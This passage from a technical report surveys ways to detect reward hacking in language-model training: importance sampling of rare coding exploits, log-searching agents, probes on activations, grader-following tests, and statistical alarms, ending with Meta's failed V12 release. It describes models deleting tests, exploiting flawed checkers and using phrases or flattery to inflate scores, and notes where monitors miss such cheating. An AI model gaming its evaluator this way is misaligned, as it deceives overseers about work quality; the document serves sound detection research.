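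Teams can also run perturbation tests on an evaluator before training begins. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes an open-source tool that checks whether a judge's scores stay stable when an edit preserves the meaning and change when it doesn't. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu apply three simple perturbations to benchmarks that grade replies against rubrics. Such tests can find a weakness in the evaluator, but only tests on the current policy's replies can show whether the policy has begun to exploit it.

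### Estimating exploits while they are rare

If a policy exploits its evaluator once in 200,000 replies, a team that samples 10,000 will probably see no exploits. Importance sampling can estimate such a rate from far fewer replies. The team samples in a way that makes exploits more common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

Suppose a coding model begins its reasoning with "The tests have a loophole" once in 100,000 attempts, and then cheats half the time. Its rate of cheating by this route is 0.00001 × 0.5, or 5 in a million. A second model, the donor, writes the same opening one time in ten. The team collects 100 openings from the donor and lets the original model continue each one. About ten begin with the loophole, and about five of those lead to cheating. Each counts only in proportion to how much less likely the opening was under the original model:

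weight = 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001.

The estimate is 5 × 0.0001 / 100, which is again 5 in a million. This estimate took 100 attempts, whereas ordinary sampling would need an average of 200,000 to find one case.

The method fails if the model usually cheats by a route that the donor seldom takes. Suppose half the original model's attempts begin in an ordinary way, and one in 1,000 of these ends in cheating by accident. This adds 500 in a million to the true rate. If the donor writes the ordinary opening only once in 10,000 times, 99 samples in 100 won't contain it, and the estimate will be about a hundred times too low. If a sample does contain it and the model then cheats, that single case has a weight of 5,000 and raises the estimate to 50, which is impossible for a probability. A single sample therefore almost always gives a wrong estimate, even though the average over many samples is right.

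EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the method in 2026 with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It used about 1,200 programming problems whose automatic checkers had deliberate flaws, and each problem included a hint that explained the flaw. One checker, for example, skipped all its tests if the program contained a certain phrase. EleutherAI trained the model on solutions that exploited some kinds of flaw and measured how often it exploited other kinds.

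To make a donor, the researchers trained a copy of the model on exploiting solutions without any reasoning, then let the copy reason before answering. Because the training had not directly targeted the reasoning, the copy's reasoning still resembled the original model's, but it often led to an exploit. The researchers used the first words of this reasoning as the openings. At the early checkpoints, they also measured the true exploit rate by sampling 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

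| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that a run is safe.

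The estimates are probably low because the donor's openings discuss the exploit from the start, while most early exploits seem to have been accidents. Of the 56 exploits found at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came after reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44 this share had fallen to 17%. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for stated intentions to cheat would therefore miss many of the earliest cases.

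The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. The researchers fitted a line to the first few estimates for each kind of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit in more than 10% of attempts. Six kinds passed this threshold and ten controls didn't. The AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 5, and 1.00 with one more checkpoint, at about step 13. Openings from a donor in another model family gave AUCs of 0.63 and 0.82, and openings written by Claude gave 0.27 and 0.52.

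These results are less impressive than they look, because only two of the ten controls came from the model that had trained on exploits. The other eight came from training on unrelated data. A rule that scored exploits only by whether they came from the exploit-trained model would rank the six above the eight unrelated controls and tie them with the other two, giving an AUC of exactly 0.90. The later result of 1.00 means the slopes also ranked the six above those two, which a random order would do one time in 28. EleutherAI says it can't draw a confident conclusion from two such cases.

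Training also differed from what a product team faces. The researchers gave the model exploits to imitate, so exploitation rose smoothly and predictably, whereas in RL a policy has to find the exploit itself. The method also needs example exploits to train the donor, so it can't estimate the rate of an exploit nobody has thought of.

The published comparison did not include an alarm based on ordinary counting, although the measured rate of exploits rose steadily from the first checkpoint. Importance sampling is more useful when counting finds no exploits, as with the four kinds that the researchers never saw before checkpoint 25. Testing the method in RL runs, including some where the model never learns to cheat, could show whether the trend gives useful warning of exploits like these.

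### Agents that search training logs

A monitor that reads the policy's outputs can look for exploits nobody has listed, but how it searches matters a lot. Wang and colleagues built an agent to investigate training logs and tested it on the six planted-bias runs in which exploitation occurred. The agent saw the prompts, grading criteria, replies and total scores at each step, but not the planted bonus. It could read any part of the log and write programs to analyse it.

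In its successful searches, the agent first compared early and late replies to find a suspicious change. It then counted how often the suspected habit appeared at several points in the run, narrowed down where the rise began, and read more replies around that point. The main comparison was with a fixed monitor that used the same language model as the agent, Qwen3.5-plus. The monitor read three replies at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, together with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately. Wang and colleagues also gave the log to Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model.

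The table gives the error in each estimated onset, in training steps. A minus sign means that the estimate was too early.

| Run | Onset | Search agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 68 | +7 | +23 | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | −5 | +5 | missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | +16 | +104 | +53 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | +82 | +40 | −18 |
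| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | −6 | +14 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | +4 | +12 | −146 |

The search agent's average error was 20 steps, compared with 33 for Claude Code. The fixed monitor's was 72 in the three runs where it raised an alarm. Showing the fixed monitor the training scores did not help, since it still missed three runs. The search agent's estimates for the same run typically varied by about 8 steps between repeated trials, compared with about 160 for the fixed monitor.

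Small samples probably explain some of the fixed monitor's misses. If 20% of replies show a habit, a sample of three has a 51% chance of containing no examples of it. The habit may also look normal in a single reply. A friendly closing line is suspicious only if most replies now have one and few did before, and a monitor that judges each step separately can't detect that change.

The agent read the complete log after training had ended, when the habit was obvious, and worked backwards to its start. During a live run it would have to notice the habit from the log so far, so the errors in the table are not lead times. When Wang and colleagues limited the number of searches, the agent often placed the onset much too late, in some runs near the end of training. This suggests that a limited search mainly finds exploits that are already widespread.

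The test also did not measure the false-alarm rate. When the fixed monitor raised its alarm 146 steps early, it may have detected the first signs of self-praise or reacted to something harmless. A better test would give the agent the log only up to each checkpoint and would include the two planted-bias runs in which exploitation never began.

The agent's explanation also needs checking. A version with a different language model placed the start of the HealthBench self-praise to within one step, but wrongly described the exploit as a formatting template. A team that relied on that description to change its evaluator would have fixed the wrong problem. Cost is not much of an obstacle. The search used about 1.7 million tokens and cost roughly five cents per run, compared with about a third of a cent for the fixed monitor.

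### Reading code and activations

Cheating by a coding agent often leaves clear evidence, such as a deleted test. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such evidence to compare several kinds of monitor. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. The model could edit the tests in some attempts but not in others. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, looking for shortcuts such as tampering with tests or writing the expected answers into the program. A simple rule labelled the rest.

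The labels count a shortcut even if it failed. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test, but another test still fails. Labels that cover only successful exploits would mark this attempt as innocent. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on such labels had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting attempts. Most were worse than guessing because they had learned to treat failed shortcuts as signs of honesty. The same types of monitor reached 0.95 or more when the labels covered every attempt.

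Counting attempts may also help with early warning. On the test problems with editable tests, there were 2,478 shortcut attempts but only 333 successful exploits, so a team that counts attempts has about seven times as many events for detecting a rise as one that counts only successes.

Several of the monitors use probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Jiang and colleagues tested probes on the activations that the agent produces as it writes code. They compared these with a probe that first asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the activations at that point. They also tested a classifier that uses only 22 features of the finished code and tests, and they asked Qwen3-8B itself to judge the attempts. The AUCs compare honest and cheating attempts at the same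 problem:

| Monitor | Tests editable | Tests read-only | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 36 ms |
| Classifier on code features | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1 ms |
| Probe while writing code | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3 ms |
| Probe after the honesty question | 0.990 | 0.998 | 31 ms |
| Writing probes plus code features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8 ms |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts, while the probes that used the honesty question caught 91–93%.

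Across all the problems, the combined monitor's AUC was 0.997 and the language-model judge's was 0.785. This doesn't show that probes are generally better than judges, because the judge was a small model given only a prompt, while the probes were trained on 133,009 labelled attempts by the model they monitored. The classifier on code features was trained on the same labels and did almost as well without using activations, so the labelled examples probably mattered more than access to the model's internals. A team without such examples should not expect similar results from a probe.

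The agent's instructions also encouraged cheating by telling it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". About a fifth of its attempts were shortcuts. If only one attempt in 1,000 were a shortcut, ten out of eleven flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues have not measured the monitor's accuracy on deployed agents, and apart from one test with Llama 3.1, all the detection results come from a single model.

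Monitors that read activations can raise an alarm before a reply is complete. Given only the first three quarters of the agent's final turn, the best writing probe had an AUC of 0.949. This could help a system stop an agent before its code runs. The study doesn't measure how many training steps of warning the probe would give.

Training a policy against a monitor can weaken the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before this training is a poor guide to how well the monitor will withstand it.

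### Testing whether the model follows its grader

A model might also learn a more general habit of doing whatever it expects its grader to reward. This could lead it to exploit loopholes that no monitor has seen. A team can test for this habit by putting the grader's preferences in conflict with those of the people the model is supposed to serve and seeing which the model follows.

To set up the conflict, the team trains a copy of the model to believe that its grader rewards one thing and that its users or developers want another. Repeating this with versions from different stages of training would show whether later versions favor what the grader rewards more often.

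A team that builds such a test should choose behaviors of equal merit and swap them between two copies of the model. Suppose one copy learns that its grader prefers British spelling and its users prefer American, while the other learns the reverse. If the first follows its grader in 70% of replies and the second in 50%, the model somewhat favors British spelling. Averaging the two cancels that preference and gives 60%, compared with 50% for a model that doesn't favor its grader. The team can repeat the test at every release and watch for a rise in this average.

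The test works without a list of exploits, an outside judge of quality or a known flaw in the evaluator, but every version tested needs extra training, and teaching the model new beliefs may change its behavior in other ways. A tendency to please the grader does harm only where the grader is wrong, so a team could treat a rise in the measure as an early warning only after seeing it precede a fall in quality in several runs.

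A model can also exploit its evaluator without knowing what its evaluator rewards. The planted-bias runs rewarded particular phrases, and the policy could learn to use them simply because replies with them scored higher. Many of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment also seem to have been accidents. A model that shows no tendency to cater to its grader may still pick up such habits, and feature counts are more likely to reveal them.

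## Setting baselines, alarms and stopping rules

A team has to decide whether the number it gets from a feature count or a second judge justifies delaying a release. To do that, it needs a baseline to compare the number with and a threshold that healthy releases rarely cross.

### Why one baseline is not enough

Suppose a team scores every release out of 100 on a trusted measure and blocks any release that scores more than 1 point below the previous one. If ten releases in a row each lose 0.5 points, all ten pass, even though the total loss is 5 points. Comparing each release with the model from before the first loss would have blocked the third release, which was 1.5 points down.

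Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the decline in quality that occurs when successive drugs win approval by proving that each is not much worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software that keeps learning. An update was acceptable if it improved either the detection of illness or the recognition of healthy patients and made the other no more than 5 percentage points worse. The simulated developer lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, then swapped them in the next update. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When updates were compared only with the last approved version, both measures ended significantly worse than they began.

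A team that uses only a frozen baseline has a different problem, because it can miss the loss of later gains. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between decline and improvement. Comparing them only with the original model worked about as badly as approving everything. If a product's score has risen from 70 to 80, a check against the original still allows it to fall back to 70.

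The policies that prevented bio-creep compared each update with every version approved so far. They ran the tests from the oldest version to the newest and stopped at the first failure, so the individual tests didn't need stricter thresholds. One policy also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds, or about 1.3% per round. A variant for a language model would need fewer comparisons if it tested each release against only its predecessor, a frozen early model and the best release so far. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such error limits hold only if the data don't change over time. An anchor set keeps the prompts constant, but what users want can still change.

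A frozen model also becomes less informative as a baseline as the product improves. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tests 22 baseline models in more than 850,000 paired comparisons and finds that the strongest and weakest models make the worst baselines. Suppose a new release wins only 45% of comparisons with its predecessor. If the predecessor was level with the frozen model, the win rate against the frozen model falls from 50% to 45%. If the predecessor beat the frozen model 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a fall to 94%, which takes between four and five times as many comparisons to detect. When the win rate against the frozen model gets that high, the team should add a more recent frozen baseline and keep the old one.

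### Linking scores when the evaluator changes

Suppose the old evaluator gave the last release an average of 0.70, and its replacement gives the new release 0.74. To find out whether quality rose, the team has both evaluators score the same saved replies to the anchor set. If the old one averages 0.62 and the new one 0.69, the replacement scores 0.07 higher on the same text. The new release would therefore score about 0.67 on the old scale, which is 0.03 below the last release.

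*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay grading, found shifts of this size. Upgrading a judge within the same model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of five such shifts. Correcting a judge's scores took 30 to 100 human-scored essays, which was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove.

Subtracting a constant works only if the two evaluators differ by a constant. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals:

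| Replacement | Change in scores | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Correct the average |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Fell by 0.80 standard deviations for weak proposals and rose by 0.43 for strong ones | Score old material again with the new judge |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge |

They also tried a linking formula, new score = γ × old score + δ. Fitted to 24 anchors, it failed to explain two thirds of the average shift for either Qwen or Gemma. With 40 or more proposals, it usually corrected about three quarters of Qwen's average shift. Even when fitted to the full pool, however, it explained less than 8% of the variation between proposals. The formula can therefore get the average score roughly right while getting the scores of single replies wrong.

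Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it scores anything important. The team should reject the judge if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good items from bad ones. If the old and new judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's rankings agree with its own on a second pass, the team should rescore old material. If only the scale has shifted, and this has moved more than 10% of items across the pass mark, calibration is enough.

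These thresholds are provisional because the researchers settled on them after seeing much of the data. Applied strictly, the ranking test would also have flagged Qwen, whose shift they treat mainly as a change of scale. A small audit can understate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of a larger pool. Calibration reduced the larger pool's figure to 19%.

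A team comparing two releases can avoid linking by having the current evaluator score saved replies from both. It still needs linking for long-running charts and fixed thresholds, where the errors accumulate with each evaluator replacement. If each link has a standard error of 0.01, ten replacements in a row give a standard error of about 0.03.

An evaluator that runs on another company's servers may change without notice, so a falling score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with 200 human-labelled anchor items. The current judge rescores one of them after every few product replies. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the alarm on product scores goes off, the method waits for 300 more replies and attributes the change to the judge if the alarm on anchor scores has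 gone off by then.

Li simulated 120 streams in which a stricter prompt changed the judge, and the rule identified the judge in 110. The anchors have to react faster than the product monitor. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs when it used a smaller set of 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often. It never made this error with the full set. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the judge score every reply. Finding that the judge changed does not rule out a real decline in the product, which half of the 120 streams also contained, so the team still has to correct the scores and test again.

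### How false alarms add up

If ten independent indicators each have a 1% chance of firing on a healthy release, the chance that at least one fires is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A company with monthly releases would get about one false alarm a year. With a release every five hours, a pace the AI coding tool Cursor has reached, false alarms would come about every two days. A seven-day user test would span about 33 of these release cycles and have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm.

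Indicators are rarely independent, because a change in users' requests can move several at once. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and three indicators firing together may be weaker evidence than they seem.

It is better to set thresholds from the number of false alarms the team can handle. With a release every five hours, one false alarm a month is one in 144 releases, so each of ten indicators may fire on about 0.07% of healthy releases. This limit keeps the total to about one a month at most, whether or not the indicators are correlated, but it makes each indicator less sensitive. For a normally distributed indicator, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 3.2 standard deviations, and the chance of catching a shift of 3 standard deviations in a single release drops from 75% to 42%. The team also can't confirm such a low rate directly, because that would take about 4,300 healthy releases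 without an alarm.

Another option is to keep the 1% threshold and act only when the same indicator fires on two releases in a row. If the noise is independent between releases, two false alarms in a row occur in one of every 10,000 pairs, and waiting for the second alarm delays the response by only one five-hour cycle. But a change in users' requests often lasts longer than five hours, so consecutive false alarms will be more common than one in 10,000.

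### Tests that allow repeated looks

The same problem arises within one test if the team checks the result as data arrive and stops as soon as it looks significant. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" when monitored this way. In Li's experiments, a standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated at every observation, gave false alarms in 75% of unchanging streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed for repeated checks gave false alarms in 3%.

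Such a test works like a series of bets. Suppose raters compare replies from a new release and an old one, and an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets 20% of their current total on the old release in each comparison. Their total is multiplied by 1.2 when the old release wins and by 0.8 when the new one wins. If the new release is at least as good, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most one in twenty, however often the team checks. The team can therefore block the release as soon as the total reaches 20 units.

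If the new release wins only 40% of comparisons, this takes about 150 comparisons on average. If it wins 45%, the gains and losses from a 20% stake almost exactly cancel, so the test makes no progress. A 10% stake would take about 600 comparisons. Li's test handles this by adjusting the stakes to earlier results. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that Adobe has built into its A/B testing service.

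The guarantee covers one comparison, so a team that starts a new test with every release must still divide its allowance for false alarms among the tests.

### A worked CUSUM chart

Several slightly high readings in a row can be stronger evidence than one extreme reading. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. For each release, the team subtracts the indicator's normal average and divides by its normal standard deviation to get y, then computes

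C(now) = max(0, C(before) + y − k).

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k, usually half the shift the team wants to catch, keeps small random excesses from accumulating. Because C can't fall below zero, a run of low readings doesn't delay a later alarm.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control, gives an example with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The readings could be the percentage of replies that contain a list. The true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at release 8.

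| Release | Reading | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm goes off at release 12, the fifth release with the higher average. An ordinary control chart never goes off, because it requires a reading more than 3 standard deviations from the average, which here means above 65. The highest reading came at release 4, before the average rose.

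The chapter also gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

| True shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Ordinary chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If a CUSUM chart gives a false alarm every 465 releases on average, a team releasing every five hours would get one about every 97 days from a single chart and about every ten days from ten independent charts. With monthly releases, the chart would need most of a year to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so a team on that schedule should chart training checkpoints or weekly samples instead.

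A CUSUM can also catch the ten half-point losses if each reading is the release's score minus the frozen model's score. With measurement noise of 1 point, C passes 5 at around the sixth release, when the product has lost 3 points. Blocking every release that measures more than 1 point below the frozen model would react sooner, but it would also block 16% of healthy releases.

These figures depend on the team knowing the indicator's normal average. An estimate from fifteen healthy releases still has a standard error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is off by half a standard deviation, false alarms come roughly every 38 releases instead of every 465, as the table shows. The chart also requires an indicator that stays level in healthy training, so KL divergence and entropy are poor choices.

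After a rollback, the team can start C at h/2 instead of zero in case the problem remains. This shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10 readings to 6 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* outlines the international standard ISO 7870-4, which covers further decision rules.

### Stopping after two falls in a row

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler rule, which stops a training run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. They simulated a shared computing service with 200 training jobs, 80% of which used RLHF, and evaluated each RLHF job after every 15% of its training. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept rising.

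| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The false-alarm rates look lower than they should because they include healthy jobs that didn't use RLHF. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, the rate is 100% for the last rule and probably about 2.3% for two consecutive falls, which is still low.

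The larger problem is that the training curves were synthetic. Healthy runs improved to the end, so their scores rarely fell twice in a row. Real runs often level off. If quality is flat and the evaluation noise is random, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order, and about half of all runs would trigger the rule within six evaluations. Zhang and colleagues say that the main missing step is to test the rule on real training records. Miao and colleagues did use their outlier test to stop a real training run early.

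Even in the simulation, more evaluation noise made the rule worse. With a standard deviation of 0.05 on each score, recall dropped to 88.9% and the false-alarm rate rose to 7.2%. At 0.12, the figures were 69.6% and 14.0%. Changing the number of falls required didn't help much. Stopping after a single fall ended 127 jobs when only about 92 were declining, while requiring four falls ended only two, because most jobs finished first.

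The rule also fires only after quality has fallen. If quality peaks at 60% of training, the two falls appear at the 75% and 90% evaluations, when the run is nearly over. Without early stopping, 34.5% of computing time went to training after the peak, and the rule reduced this only to 26.9%. Evaluating every 5% of training reduced it to 17.6%.

Within a training run, a stopping rule that waits for two worse checkpoints wastes computing time but does little other damage, because the team can still release the best checkpoint. If a team applies the same rule to live releases, users will have received two worse versions before it takes effect.

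### Matching the response to the evidence

The indicator in the earlier example of the prosecutor's fallacy was right in 17% of the cases where it rose. That is too weak to justify a rollback but may justify paying for more labels. Suppose the team follows each alarm with a blind audit that catches 80% of bad releases and fails 5% of healthy ones. Failing the audit raises the chance that a release is bad from 17% to 77%, while passing lowers it to 4%.

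Holding a release makes sense when the probability that it is bad, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the harm from delaying it. At a probability of 17%, the damage has to be about six times the harm from the delay, but at 77% it only has to be 1.3 times as large.

If the new labels show that the evaluator overrates some feature while quality is still steady, the team can refresh the evaluator and continue. It then has to link the new scores to the old ones and set new baselines for its charts. The team can also change the training data instead of stopping. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose the order of training problems and to find prompts likely to lead to exploitation. In real training runs, the resulting changes delayed the onset of exploitation by 97% and improved task performance. Going from easy problems to hard ones made exploitation worse, as did sampling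 more attempts per problem.

Holding a release does little harm when the next one is due in five hours, but much more when users have waited months for it. The team should roll back a bad release once it is live and an audit has confirmed the decline, after first checking that the judge hasn't changed. It then has to retrain from the older version, since a damaged policy may not recover. It should also keep conversations with the bad release out of the next training set until someone has reviewed them, because they can teach the next model the same exploit.

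Teams should write down their baselines, alarms and stopping rules before they see the results. A fixed limit, such as the 65% that Meta adopted for reward-model win rates, makes it harder to explain away a bad number on release day.

### Refreshing the evaluator when over-optimisation appears

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used signs of over-optimisation to decide when to update the evaluator. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. The evaluator was also Qwen3-8B, with a grading rubric in its instructions. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new stories. If its average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, the team generated new rubrics from fresh expert feedback. Otherwise, training continued.

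Over four rounds, this method recovered up to 35% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, using about 3,000 expert judgments, roughly a fiftieth of the number direct training used. Training against the original evaluator recovered 8%. However, performance hardly improved after the first update. Most of the expert's judgments went into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between rubrics. Each rubric needed only ten graded stories, but comparing the candidates took 800.

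The researchers considered the checks worthwhile because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. But some over-optimisation has already happened by the time the trigger fires, so a team copying this method would be safer resuming from the checkpoint before the fall.

A team would also need to define the alarm threshold carefully. With 100 stories per check, the standard error of the average score is a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores. If the threshold were one standard deviation of individual scores, the alarm would miss anything short of a collapse in the average. If it were one standard error of the change between checks, the alarm would go off in 16% of checks even if nothing had changed.

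Another possible trigger is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the expert's, which fell faster in runs that were easier to over-optimise. But measuring it accurately took about 1,000 judgments, and in some later rounds it was still positive while the expert's scores fell.

Ye and Benton got better results by fine-tuning the evaluator on the expert's written feedback and updating it on a fixed schedule, every 500 to 800 steps for the story writer. This recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. These results don't show that schedules work better than triggers, because the fine-tuned evaluators were also more robust and learned from more data, and they ran each method only once or twice.

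The right interval between updates depends on the evaluator. One that learned only from the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, so updating it every 800 steps would leave the policy training on a bad signal most of the time. A team can closely watch one round to measure how many steps pass before over-optimisation begins, then set the interval shorter than that.

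### When an indicator becomes a target

Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking using Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same applies to warning signs. If an evaluator overrates an excited tone and the team penalises emojis, the policy can switch to exclamation marks and keep its high score. The emoji count then drops to zero, and the team can no longer use it to detect the exploit.

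Using the indicator to select releases has a similar effect, even if training never uses it. Suppose a training recipe always produces an exploiting model, and an alarm catches 80% of such models. If the team responds to each alarm by retraining with a new random seed, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass. The model that passes still exploits the evaluator, so after a blocked release the team should change the recipe or the evaluator before retraining.

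Repeated selection also leaves behind the exploits that the indicator can't detect. Suppose flattery and invented citations are equally common exploits, and an indicator catches 80% of releases that use flattery but none that invent citations. The first check catches 40% of exploiting releases. Only 17% of the exploiting releases that pass use flattery, so a second check with the same indicator would catch about 13% of those remaining, even if its errors were independent between checks.

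Testing on fresh data prevents one form of this problem. Feng and colleagues judge an update only on data collected after the developer has proposed it, so the developer can't tune the update to the test. But fresh data don't help against an exploit the indicator can't detect.

A team can therefore keep some indicators in reserve, out of both training and routine release decisions. But if a third of the human ratings go to the reserve, the standard error of the main audit grows by 22%, and so does the smallest decline it can reliably detect. The reserved indicators also have to differ in kind from the active ones, which may mean paying for expert reviews or waiting for delayed outcomes.

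A reserved indicator may show a problem in a release that has passed every other check. Ignoring the problem would harm users, but each time the team acts on a reserved indicator, that indicator becomes a little more like the active ones. One compromise is to examine the reserve on a fixed schedule, such as every tenth release, and to stop shipping if it shows a serious decline. The people who train the model should learn only whether the release passed. Once the team has used an indicator's details to fix a problem, it should move that indicator to the active set and add a new one to the reserve.

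## What happened in models retrained on user feedback

Several companies have described what went wrong when they trained models on user feedback, or on rewards meant to stand in for it. Readers can use these accounts to check the indicators against products with real users, but most give few numbers, and only Meta's covers enough releases to compare a bad one with good ones.

### Meta's failed release V12

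For each release after the public launch, Nie and colleagues report two results from the week-long A/B test. Breadth measures how regularly the average user engaged. Depth measures how much people engaged, excluding those who didn't. Before each test, the team also calculated reward-model win rates against the previous release for user traffic and for internal traffic, which comes from contractors and Meta staff.

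| Release | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Gap in points | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
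| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V12 had the highest win rate of the eight on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. This gap could have warned the team at least a week before the engagement results came in. Nie and colleagues later called the gap a critical warning, but their account does not show that anyone delayed V12 because of it.

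It is unclear whether the prompts, the training data, or both exposed the problem, because Nie and colleagues describe the two win rates in one place as results on two kinds of traffic and in another as results from reward models trained on each kind. Changing only the form of the reward model did not help. A reward model that read both replies together, instead of scoring each separately, still preferred V12 on 66.8% of user prompts.

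After V12, Meta limited win rates to 65%, with 60% as the ideal. The limit is based on one failure, and the table offers little support for it. Applied to user traffic, it flags V11, V12 and V14, but V11 and V14 were among Meta's most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, although V14's win rate was 68.1%. Elsewhere they mention a limit of 70%, which only V12 exceeds, by less than a point. A limit of 15 points on the gap also flags only V12, and both V12 and the other releases are further from that limit. But anyone can find such a rule after seeing the table, and no false alarms in seven releases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%.

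The failure was small. The 95% interval for the change in depth ran from −5.6% to −0.2%, and breadth hardly changed. V12's training may also have been unusual. Nie and colleagues cite its failure as one reason not to use predictions of user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as direct rewards in RL. This suggests that V12 may have been trained on them, in which case its win rate is weaker evidence of what is safe for a policy trained only on annotators' choices.

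Emoji use might have given an earlier warning. Nie and colleagues write that it spiked at V11 and V12. Since V11 was a success, an alarm based on emoji use at that release would have been either false or, if the same habit later contributed to V12's failure, a warning one release ahead. Engagement data can't show which, because users may enjoy emojis at first. Blind ratings of V11's replies with and without their emojis might have settled the question.

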